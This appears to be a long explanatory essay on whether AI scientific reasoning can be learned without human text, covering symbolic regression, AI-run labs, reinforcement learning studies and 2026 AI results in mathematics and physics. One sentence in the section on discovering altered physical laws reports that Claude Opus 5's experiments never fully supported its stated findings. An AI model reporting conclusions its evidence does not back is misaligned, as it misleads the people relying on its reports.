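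More varied data might have the same effect as restricting a network's window. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu points out that several different models can predict equally well if the only task is planetary motion. Extending a curve works for a planet but fails for chaotic systems, such as three stars of similar mass orbiting each other, while Newton's laws cover both. A network trained to predict many kinds of motion might therefore learn to use forces because they are the simplest method that covers them all. Liu presents this as a promising direction but has not shown that it works.

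Christou and colleagues found some support for relying on general assumptions. Training on labels for physical quantities such as angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved the forecasts. But the version that learned forces best used no such labels. Its extra training task was to predict how its own internal description of a planet would change as the planet moved, and this task would make sense for almost anything that moves. People did help it by measuring positions from the star, which told it which body was the important one.

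### Programs that write down equations

Other systems output a formula that people can read and test. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) note in *AI Feynman* that Kepler spent four years and made about 40 failed attempts before trying an ellipse. Their program automates this kind of search, known as symbolic regression. It takes a table of numbers, with a column for each variable and one for the result, and looks for a formula that calculates the result from the variables.

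Trying every formula in order of length could take longer than the age of the universe, so AI Feynman tries to simplify the problem first. For gravity, the table lists the force alongside nine variables: $G$, the two masses and the three coordinates of each body. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It uses the units of the variables to combine them into ratios, such as $a = m_2/m_1$ and $b = x_2/x_1$. This leaves six variables.
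2. It trains a neural network to imitate the unknown formula, so that it can estimate the result at points missing from the table. The network shows that shifting both bodies together along the $y$ or $z$ axis makes no difference. Only the separations matter, so two variables, $g$ and $h$, replace four.
3. It finds that the formula is a product of two parts, one that contains only $a$ and one that contains $b$, $g$ and $h$. It solves each part by fitting a polynomial, after turning the second part upside down.

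The result is equivalent to Newton's law:

$$\frac{F}{G m_1^2/x_1^2} = \frac{a}{(b-1)^2 + g^2 + h^2}$$

The program AI Feynman found all 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while the best earlier program they tested found 71. On a harder set of equations, it raised the success rate from 15% to 90%. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that is typically orders of magnitude more robust to noise and bad data.

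But the table for gravity already has columns for mass and $G$. Someone had to realize that mass matters and find a way to measure it, which was a large part of discovering the law. The program also assumes that formulas in physics have consistent units, are smooth, often have symmetries and often split into simpler parts. Physicists learned this from centuries of successful formulas.

The choice of coordinates also matters. Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backward when seen from Earth, but its path relative to the Sun is a simple ellipse. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) notes that researchers have used AI Feynman to recover the orbital equation of Mars from Kepler's tables, but that such methods still rely on experts to prepare the data and especially to choose the coordinates.

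Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave their system, *AI-Newton*, 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes. It received positions, times, spring lengths and a description of each setup, but no concept of mass, force or energy. It can add, subtract, multiply, divide and take rates of change. It repeatedly picks an experiment and a few quantities, then searches for combinations of them that stay constant or equal zero. It saves any it finds as new concepts and checks whether they also work in other experiments.

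The program defined the mass of a ball, for example, by how far the ball stretches a standard spring. It found that the total of what physicists call kinetic energy stays the same in collisions. This rule fails when a ball is attached to a spring, so the program looked for a simple term to add that would make the total constant again, and found the energy stored in the spring. After adding similar terms for gravity, it had the conservation of energy. It also recovered Newton's second law and the law of gravitation. On average, it defined about 90 concepts and found about 50 general laws in 1,200 rounds.

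AI-Newton sometimes found a second definition of mass, based on how fast a ball bounces on a spring, and found that the two definitions give the same number. Physicists call these gravitational and inertial mass, and their equality was one of Einstein's starting points for general relativity.

Fang and colleagues describe the system as having no prior physical knowledge. That is fair for concepts, but its search method contains a good deal of physics. People told it to treat quantities that stay constant as important, and to try to fix a law that fails by adding a term. They also chose experiments that isolate one effect at a time, whereas Galileo and Newton had to work out for themselves that a ball on a slope was worth studying.

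*Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) extends the step-by-step approach by proposing a "chain" of symbolic regressions, because complicated laws are hard to find in a single step.

People already knew every law named in these tests, so they knew in advance that a short formula existed and which variables it involved. The tests used known laws partly because a test needs a known answer, so the results don't show that the programs couldn't find a new law.

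### Why choosing experiments helps

Even a perfect learner can't learn what its observations don't contain, such as the mass of a light planet. Liu illustrates this with Newton's formula for kinetic energy, $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$, which differs from Einstein's by less than one part in 100 million at the Earth's orbital speed, but by 24% at half the speed of light. An AI that only ever observed slow objects would have no reason to prefer Einstein's formula, however much data it had.

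An AI that can choose what to measure can look for cases where its theories predict different results. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) describes an example in a simulated room with altered physics. A red ball and a blue ball collided and changed colors, then collided again and changed back. Either the balls were swapping colors, or each ball was flipping between red and blue. Both explanations predict the same result when a red ball hits a blue one, so OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra made two red balls collide. Both stayed red, which showed that the balls were swapping colors.

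The value of an experiment can be measured in bits. If $h$ stands for a theory, $P(h)$ for its probability and $Y$ for the result, the expected information is

$$I = H(Y) - \sum_h P(h)\,H(Y \mid h)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If the two color theories are equally likely, another red–blue collision gives zero bits and the red–red collision gives one. With 1,000 equally likely theories, ten yes-or-no experiments could be enough to find the right one if each rules out half of those that remain. Nature supplies the results, so no person has to judge them. This makes experiments a very attractive training signal for an AI that learns without people, provided that the right theory is among those it considers.

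Yang and colleagues tested how well 12 language models can discover physical laws without being told what to look for. Each of the 14 simulated scenes had one altered law, and the models could push, throw and hold objects and build tools such as pendulums. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the law correctly and support it with experiments. GPT-6-Astra succeeded 16.7% of the time, and the other 11 models never did. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 identified the law as often as GPT-6-Astra, but its experiments never fully supported its reports.

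| Condition for GPT-6-Astra | Discovery rate |
|---|---|
| Free exploration, up to 100 turns | 16.7% |
| Told to look for an altered law and given a clue | 28.6% |
| Up to 500 turns | 14.3% |
| Not allowed to build tools | 4.8% |

More time didn't help because the model usually stopped after about 40 turns, sometimes with questions still open. Other models failed to follow up on surprises. In one scene, a red ball started moving by itself. GPT-6-Astra dropped its plan to investigate, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded the same event and carried on with its planned tests. All 12 models had learned a lot about ordinary physics from human text and could compare it with what they observed, whereas a system trained from scratch would first have to learn what is ordinary.

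Being able to act doesn't guarantee that an AI learns the laws of its environment. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied programs that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum, partly by predicting what their actions will do. Some that worked from images did their tasks well even though their predictions were wrong after only a few steps, because other parts of the program had learned to make up for the errors. Rewarding success at a task can therefore produce skill without an accurate model, just as rewarding good forecasts produced a program that predicted ellipses without learning the forces behind them.

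### Laboratories run by AI

Real experiments avoid the limits of a simulator, and AI systems can now carry out many of them. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them and measure the results, while an AI agent interprets the data and proposes the next round. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the lab works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But the robots can't always recover when a rack jams or a sample spills, and then a graduate student gets an alert, even in the middle of the night.

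The results can also be unreliable. A measurement works as an automatic check only if the program that interprets it is right. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. They later had to correct the paper after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

Most such laboratories can run only the procedures their builders prepared. In October 2026, Bai, Zhao and colleagues presented *Self-Building Labs*, a system that designs a laboratory's layout, builds a simulation of it and develops the robot skills that a new experiment needs. They used it to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light shines on them. One experiment took 19 robotic stages and tested 96 mixtures, which had to stay at 60 °C for eight hours. People set the goal and approved the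 plans.

That day's work averages one mixture every five minutes, far too slow for a learner that needs as many trials as AlphaZero did. More laboratories would help, but they would cost more. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking an answer costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. For example, a yes-or-no test that is wrong 10% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits of information instead of one.

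Choosing trials well makes up for some of this. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an AI agent that searches for the best oxidant for making a dye. In a replay of stored laboratory data, the agent found the best option at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 when the options were tested in random order. Halving the number of trials is useful, but a learner that starts with random weights would need a far larger reduction.

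These laboratories also have an easier goal than finding laws. They look for a better material or recipe among options that people have defined, and they can measure which is best. AI-Newton and the models in the altered rooms had to find a general rule, but they worked in simulations, where trials are quick and someone had already written the rule into the program.

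## How much of today's AI skill in science comes from human text?

AI-Newton and the models in the altered rooms looked for laws that somebody already knew, but during 2026 language models began to settle open questions. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 language-model agents, which could run programs and send messages, worked at the same time and found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then wrote it out in Lean, whose proof checker confirmed it.

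In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted a central assumption of computer science. Take a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all, and with $n$ variables there are $2^n$ choices. According to the exponential time hypothesis, every algorithm for this problem needs $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that apart from a less important factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes

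$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. This exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so no fixed $c$ works. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reached the same conclusion and reported that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with "no human input".

A third result comes from physics. To predict what happens when particles collide, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude. They make it more accurate by adding corrections called loops, each far harder to calculate than the last. Lance Dixon and colleagues took 12 years to get from three loops to eight for six particles in a simplified theory that physicists use to test methods. In August 2026, the physicist Matt von Hippel published *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026) on his blog, 4 gravitons. The post listed the ninth loop among the problems that would be a reason to "really start to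 worry" about AI if AI solved them. Claude finished the calculation by the end of the month, and von Hippel later wrote a post titled *It Got to My Field* (2026).

The researchers gave Claude one sentence describing a nine-loop scattering amplitude problem and then asked only for progress updates every few hours, according to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Claude did the calculation in two independent ways, and the results agreed on more than 100,000 coefficients. Each calculation cost between $1,000 and $2,000, and Dixon verified the result.

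### Help while solving and information from training

"No human input" means that no one helped the model while it was working on the problem. People may still have supplied a lot of information through training.

The amount of human help during the work varied. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other problems and showed them the solution. They also used a separate AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the others. Claude had much less help when, according to Anthropic, it raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to lie where the Riemann hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%. The employee in charge, who isn't a mathematician, mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe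 in yourself".

The laboratories reveal much less about training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) lists public internet data, data from partner companies, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) gives a similar list and adds text generated by its own models. Neither card gives amounts, and both describe older models than the ones behind these results. But neither company has suggested that it stopped using human text. OpenAI's agents could also read a stored copy of the internet while they worked.

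User data, such as a mathematician's conversation with a model, can contain the failed attempts and corrections that published papers leave out. It is also at the center of a dispute about credit. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working toward the Navier–Stokes problem, and Scientific American reported that OpenAI's proof used a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but the company can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Fortnow notes in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, that Buckmaster and Alpöge were building on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

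The other results also build on human research. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper cites 92 earlier works, from the 1971 paper that made the problem famous to research from 2026. For the ninth loop, Claude used the "bootstrap" method that Dixon and others had developed, which starts with every function the amplitude could be and discards those that break a physical requirement. Dixon told 第一财经, in *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想，头部AI公司加速挺进科学研究前沿* (2026), that Claude had mainly used tools physicists built over many years, and that the real breakthrough would be AI proposing new physical principles.

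OpenAI also submitted a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory that describes the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and other physicists and mathematicians reviewed it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) and wrote that it rests on earlier work without properly crediting it. A computer could check the proof, but people had to judge whether the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show this, so they devised stronger tests, which the proof passed.

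These systems have gone well beyond what people had worked out. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. Although *Open No More* (2026), on Computational Complexity, notes that this was under 10% of the problems the AI tried, no human mathematician has a comparable record. But a list of references can't show how much a system needed its sources, because a model without those 92 papers might have found another way or might have failed. To find out, researchers have to change the training and measure how the skill changes.

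### Learning from answers that a program can check

DeepSeek published both R1-Zero's training method and the model it started from, DeepSeek-V3-Base. That base model had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mainly web pages and electronic books. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the training text may have included machine-written solutions as well as human ones.

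During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and fixed rules scored each one's final answer and format. The training compared each solution with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 solutions have the right format and four have the right answer, so the rewards differ only because of the answers. If a right answer is worth one point, $\bar{r}$ is 0.25 and $s$ is 0.43. Each right solution gets $A = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm then makes every token in the right solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, including tokens that had nothing to do with the result. Useful habits appear more often in right solutions than in wrong ones, so they become more common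 over many questions.

If all 16 solutions are wrong, every $A$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. R1-Zero could start learning because its base model already got 15.6% of the AIME problems right. Training raised the score to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from many solutions raised it to 86.7%.

The base model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek had first tried the same approach on two much smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. A 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba did improve, to 47.0%, but it reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate solutions written by R1. For a model of that size, at least, imitating good solutions worked better than trial and error. R1 had itself learned from human text and from some human-edited solutions.

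R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, which suggests that reinforcement learning had started to move its reasoning away from the way people write. The reward rules did not favor staying in one language, a convention that matters to readers. When DeepSeek later added a reward for using a single language, R1's solutions became easier to read but its performance fell slightly.

### Absolute Zero

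R1-Zero's questions still came from people. In *Absolute Zero: Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues did without human questions by having a single language model both invent programming tasks and solve them. Like MINIMO, the system produces its own curriculum, but it starts from a pretrained model.

Each task uses a short program, an input and an output. Suppose the program reverses a list and adds one to each number, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 4, 3, 2. The model can turn this into three kinds of task:

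- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given several inputs and outputs, write the program.

A Python interpreter runs the program to make sure that it works and always gives the same output, and later checks the solutions. The model then tries each task several times. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing the task is

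$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is zero for a task that the model solves in all eight attempts or in none, 0.5 for one it solves four times, and 0.875 for one it solves once. The model therefore gets the most reward by proposing tasks that it can barely solve. The process can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

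Zhao and colleagues started from a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion weights. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although the training used only programs. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of the same size, which was trained on problems chosen by people. This is good evidence that people don't need to supply the problems, at least in areas where a program can check the answers.

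"Zero data" refers only to this last stage of training. Before that, Qwen2.5-Coder had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, which included a huge amount of useful code written by people and many explanations of how programs work. It could already write Python and follow English instructions. Progress also depended on the starting model. The combined gain was 5.7 points for the version with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion, but only about 3 for an 8-billion-weight Llama model from Meta. If self-play supplied most of the skill, the gap between weaker and stronger models should narrow as training goes on, but the stronger models gained more.

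A later system, *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), works without the interpreter. One copy of a model sets mathematics questions and another answers each one many times. The first copy gets its highest reward when half of the second copy's answers match its most common answer, which also serves as the answer key. R-Zero improved several base models, but as the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of correct answer keys fell from 79% to 63%, and without an outside check, the system increasingly trained on its own mistakes.

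### Does this training create ability or bring it out?

The results so far fit two explanations. Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to reason, or it might make the model use ways of reasoning that it had picked up from human text but rarely used. If the second explanation is right, a system that never saw human text would lack the reasoning that reinforcement learning draws on.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@$k$, which is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them are right, the estimate is

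$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With two right answers in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

Now take two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the easy one 30% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. Afterward it solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. Its average over the two problems changes like this:

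| Attempts per problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

With one attempt, the training appears to have nearly tripled the model's ability. With 128 attempts, it appears to have destroyed half of it.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in real models, across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them, usually at tens to hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also already assigned a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one let it solve problems that it couldn't solve before.

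One objection is that a base model can guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 12% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest AIME problems and, for most of them, found at least one solution with sound reasoning. Programming tasks, which can't be passed by guessing a number, showed the same pattern. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME even at large $k$.

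Defining ability with a very large $k$ is also a problem. A program that types at random would eventually prove any provable theorem, but nobody would say it already had the ability and only needed help to bring it out. The measure is informative when making $k$ attempts is practical and someone can recognize the right one.

### What differs between base models

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why some models improve so much. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, they gave two models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on a task that involved combining a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target number. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

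Before training, Qwen already sometimes checked its results and abandoned approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did. When Gandhi and colleagues first showed Llama a small set of examples with these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen. This worked even when the examples had wrong final answers, so Llama was learning the habits rather than the solutions. Llama also caught up after further pretraining on mathematical web text that contained more of these habits. Text can therefore supply the habits, and the reward alone was too weak to produce them in Llama.

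R1-Zero's self-checking seems to have started in its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues sampled answers from that model before any reinforcement learning and found that it already wrote remarks such as "wait" and went back over its work.

The most surprising evidence came from rewards that had nothing to do with the right answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained a mathematics version of Qwen on several kinds of reward and measured its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems:

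| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since the rewards were random | 21.4 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the 21-point gain must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen's tendency to work through problems by writing code, which became more common during training. Llama and OLMo, another open model, gained little from similar rewards.

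But part of the effect may come from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave this version of Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It completed none of the problems published after the model's release. On arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards helped. So the experiment with random rewards shows how easily researchers could draw wrong conclusions from testing one family of models, but it is much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

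### Longer training and harder problems

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia argued, in reply to Yue and colleagues, that most earlier experiments had stopped too soon, often after a few hundred training steps. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. The original model failed some logic puzzles however many attempts it made, while the trained model solved them nearly every time. On some mathematics tests, where the original model was already strong, they saw the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found.

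This result makes it hard to argue that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has. But it doesn't show that human text is unnecessary, because the model had learned from R1's written solutions before the experiment began.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues suggested how a model might build new skills from ones it already has. They invented operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names so that pretraining couldn't help, and first taught a model to do each one separately. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then taught the model to handle longer chains that it had never practiced, but imitating correct solutions to the same pairs did not. If this is typical, models may learn the parts from human text and learn to combine them by trial and error. Making each step more reliable can also bring long problems within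 reach. A 20-step derivation succeeds about once in a million attempts if each step has a 50% chance of being right, and about once in three if each has a 95% chance.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested the role of pretraining more directly in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning raised success over 128 attempts only when the practice problems were a little harder than those in pretraining. It did much less for problems that the model could already do or that were far beyond it. They also tested whether models could apply the same arithmetic in a different kind of story. This worked when about 1% of the pretraining problems had used that kind of story, but not when almost none had.

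That experiment comes closest to resolving the dispute. Each side is right about some problems, depending on how far the problem lies beyond the pretraining data. The experiment also suggests that a system may need only a small amount of the right material rather than trillions of tokens. A program wrote the material in this experiment, but whether such material has to come from people is a separate question.

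Unlike these small experiments, the 2026 discoveries include an answer that the model can't have recalled from human text. No text contained a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis before the model found one, since most experts believed the hypothesis. However, the discoveries don't show which stage of training made them possible. Claude's work on the zeta function began with 650 ideas that all failed, and succeeded only after about 60 subagents spent another day and a half searching. People outside the company don't know how often the same model would have succeeded before reinforcement learning, so they can't tell whether that training created the necessary skill or made a long search more efficient.

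### Early training without language

Another way to measure what human text contributes is to replace some of it. Several groups have trained models on sequences from a simple program, with no words or facts about the world, before training them on ordinary text.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences such as balanced brackets, where each opening bracket needs a matching one later. Training on brackets raised a small model's accuracy at finding an item hidden in a long sequence from 10% to 98%. When the researchers added a brief phase of such data before normal training, models needed 55% of the usual amount of web text, 67% of the usual computer code and 86% of the usual informal mathematics to reach the same prediction accuracy.

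Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used richer data in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at each step according to their neighbors. The researchers generated many grids, each with its own randomly chosen rule, and trained a model to predict how each would change. Because the rules differed between sequences, the model couldn't memorize one rule and had to work out each from the earlier steps, which is a small version of what a scientist does.

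After 164 million tokens of this, the model went through ordinary pretraining. It reached a given level of accuracy up to 1.6 times as fast, and its final predictions of text were up to 6% better. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text instead, about ten times as much, helped less. The model also did better on tests of arithmetic word problems and programming. Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the network before ordinary pretraining and found that the attention layers, which determine which earlier tokens the model uses for its next prediction, were the most useful part to keep.

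The skill that carries over seems to be a general one of tracking structure, such as remembering what is still open, copying from the right place and inferring a rule from examples. None of this requires knowing anything about people. This transfer is some of the best evidence for the "human-independent core" that Shah asked about, although it concerns the simplest parts of reasoning.

However, all of these models were then trained on a large amount of human text before anyone tested them on mathematics or programming. A model trained only on grids can't take such a test, because it hasn't learned what the symbols mean. The models were also small, with at most a couple of billion weights, and this head start could matter less in a model trained on trillions of tokens. No one has yet shown that generated data can replace the part of pretraining that teaches a model how to approach a physics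 problem.

### Research-level physics with and without the literature

Tests of physics research have gone from nearly impossible for AI to nearly solved in about a year. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presented 71 unpublished problems, each about as hard as a small research project for a beginning graduate student. More than 50 physicists contributed, and a program checks the answers. When the test came out in September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, solved about 4% of the problems, or about 10% when it could run code.

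*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer systems on 50 other unpublished problems, from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert would typically need up to a day to solve one, and specialists in neighboring fields would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of them, for an average of less than $3 each. The two tests contain different problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable. No single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of these 50, so Astra meets the superhuman standard on this kind of calculation.

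Astra's original score was lower, at nearly 90%. When the researchers showed it the official solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, Astra replied that the physicists had made the mistakes, and it was right about all but one of the disputed problems (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). Its skill therefore can't consist only of reproducing what experts would write.

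Chandra and colleagues also ran the test without internet access. This matters because many of the problems adapt a published calculation. One problem, for example, is to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a published result about black holes in five dimensions. A physicist would start by finding the original paper. Without the internet, Astra still solved 92% of the problems, only three fewer than with it. The score of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an openly available model, fell from 54% to 50%.

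Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have effectively memorized much of the literature in theoretical physics. Astra might also have derived some of the missing formulas from basic principles, which would be more impressive, but the test can't distinguish derivation from recall. Either way, cutting a trained model off from human papers removes very little human information, because the weights already contain it from training.

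The problems also begin at a late stage of research. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists first have to construct a theory, ask the right questions about it and turn those questions into calculations. AI has started to help with some of this. In *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), OpenAI describes how one model proposed a new formula for an amplitude involving gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, and another model proved it. In *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes working with Astra to turn an idea about the foundations of particle physics into a detailed proof. In both projects, physicists judged what was worth calculating. A program can't check that judgment the way it checks a final answer, so reinforcement learning on checkable answers can't easily train it, and human text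 remains the main place a model can learn it.

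## Why is general reasoning hard to learn from scratch?

General reasoning includes judging what is worth calculating, splitting a problem up, picking a method and noticing when to drop it. Language models can learn much of this from text. A system that never saw any text would have to discover it, which is why Shah compared the process to evolution. Random variation and natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nerve cells to a brain that can do physics. Shah did not rule out a machine doing something similar, but said that learning from people is so much easier that it will probably be the better approach in most cases.

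Garrabrant replied that designers don't have to start from nothing. They know some facts about how decisions should be made, and building these in might spare the system "a big evolution". The system would still have to learn how to reason, since he wasn't proposing to write down a complete theory of good reasoning. He accepted that without human examples it would have to search through more possible ways of thinking. He mostly set this extra searching aside because his argument was about risk, so his reply leaves open how much would remain after designers built in what they know.

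### Searching for a 40-step proof

Suppose a proof takes 40 steps, each step offers ten choices, and only one sequence of choices works. A program that chooses at random needs about $10^{40}$ attempts. At a billion attempts a second, that would take $3 \times 10^{23}$ years. Being right more often at each step makes an enormous difference:

| Chance of choosing the right step | Average number of attempts |
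|---|---|
| 10% (random) | $10^{40}$ |
| 50% | $10^{12}$ |
| 80% | 7,500 |
| 90% | 68 |

The third row comes from $1/0.8^{40}$. A program with that much skill can find the proof in an afternoon and then improve by training on it. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model starts from a similar position, while a system with random weights starts in the first row.

Shah's remark that each bit of good decision-making brings a corresponding speed-up is literally true here, because each bit of information halves the number of attempts needed. Picking one sequence out of $10^{40}$ takes about 133 bits, and a program that gets each step right 80% of the time already has about 120 of them.

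Lemmas seem to offer a way around this. Suppose someone supplies ten lemmas, each four steps from the one before, with the theorem as the tenth. Random search needs about $10^4$ attempts for each lemma, or $10^5$ in all, because the proof checker confirms each one and the program never has to find it again. Even a program with no skill finishes this search in a fraction of a second.

But the hard part is finding the lemmas. Four steps can lead to $10^4$ different statements, all correctly proved, and the checker can't identify the one that leads toward the theorem. The chance of guessing all nine intermediate lemmas is 1 in $10^{36}$, and each guess takes $10^4$ attempts at the last four steps, so without the list the program is back to $10^{40}$ attempts.

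Even a rough sense of what makes a good lemma would shorten the search a lot. If the program could narrow the $10^4$ statements at each stage to the ten most promising, and the right one was always among them, it would need about $10^{13}$ attempts, or about $10^7$ if it could narrow them to two. Mathematicians' papers contain many clues about which intermediate results are promising, and a language model can learn from them. Ota and colleagues' rule for choosing lemmas is cruder, since it doesn't aim at any particular goal.

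Most real theorems have many proofs, so random search would find one sooner than in this example. But even if the theorem in this example had a million proofs, random search would still need $10^{34}$ attempts.

A program without human text could instead learn on easier problems first. Random search solves a four-step problem in about $10^4$ attempts. If practice on many such problems taught the program to choose the right step half the time, an eight-step problem would take about 256 attempts, and practice on those could prepare it for longer ones, so it would never need anything like $10^{40}$ attempts. However, something has to supply problems of the right difficulty, as an equally strong opponent does in self-play, and what the program learns from short problems has to remain useful for long ones. The second condition is especially doubtful for general reasoning, because a program probably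 learns very little from four-line logic exercises about when to give up on a method after a month of work.

### What a learner gets from one attempt

If a learner has a chance $p$ of succeeding, a pass-or-fail result provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is at most one bit, when $p$ is 50%. When the chance of success is 1 in 10,000, it is about 0.0015 bits. A success would provide 13.3 bits, but nearly every attempt is a failure that the learner already expected.

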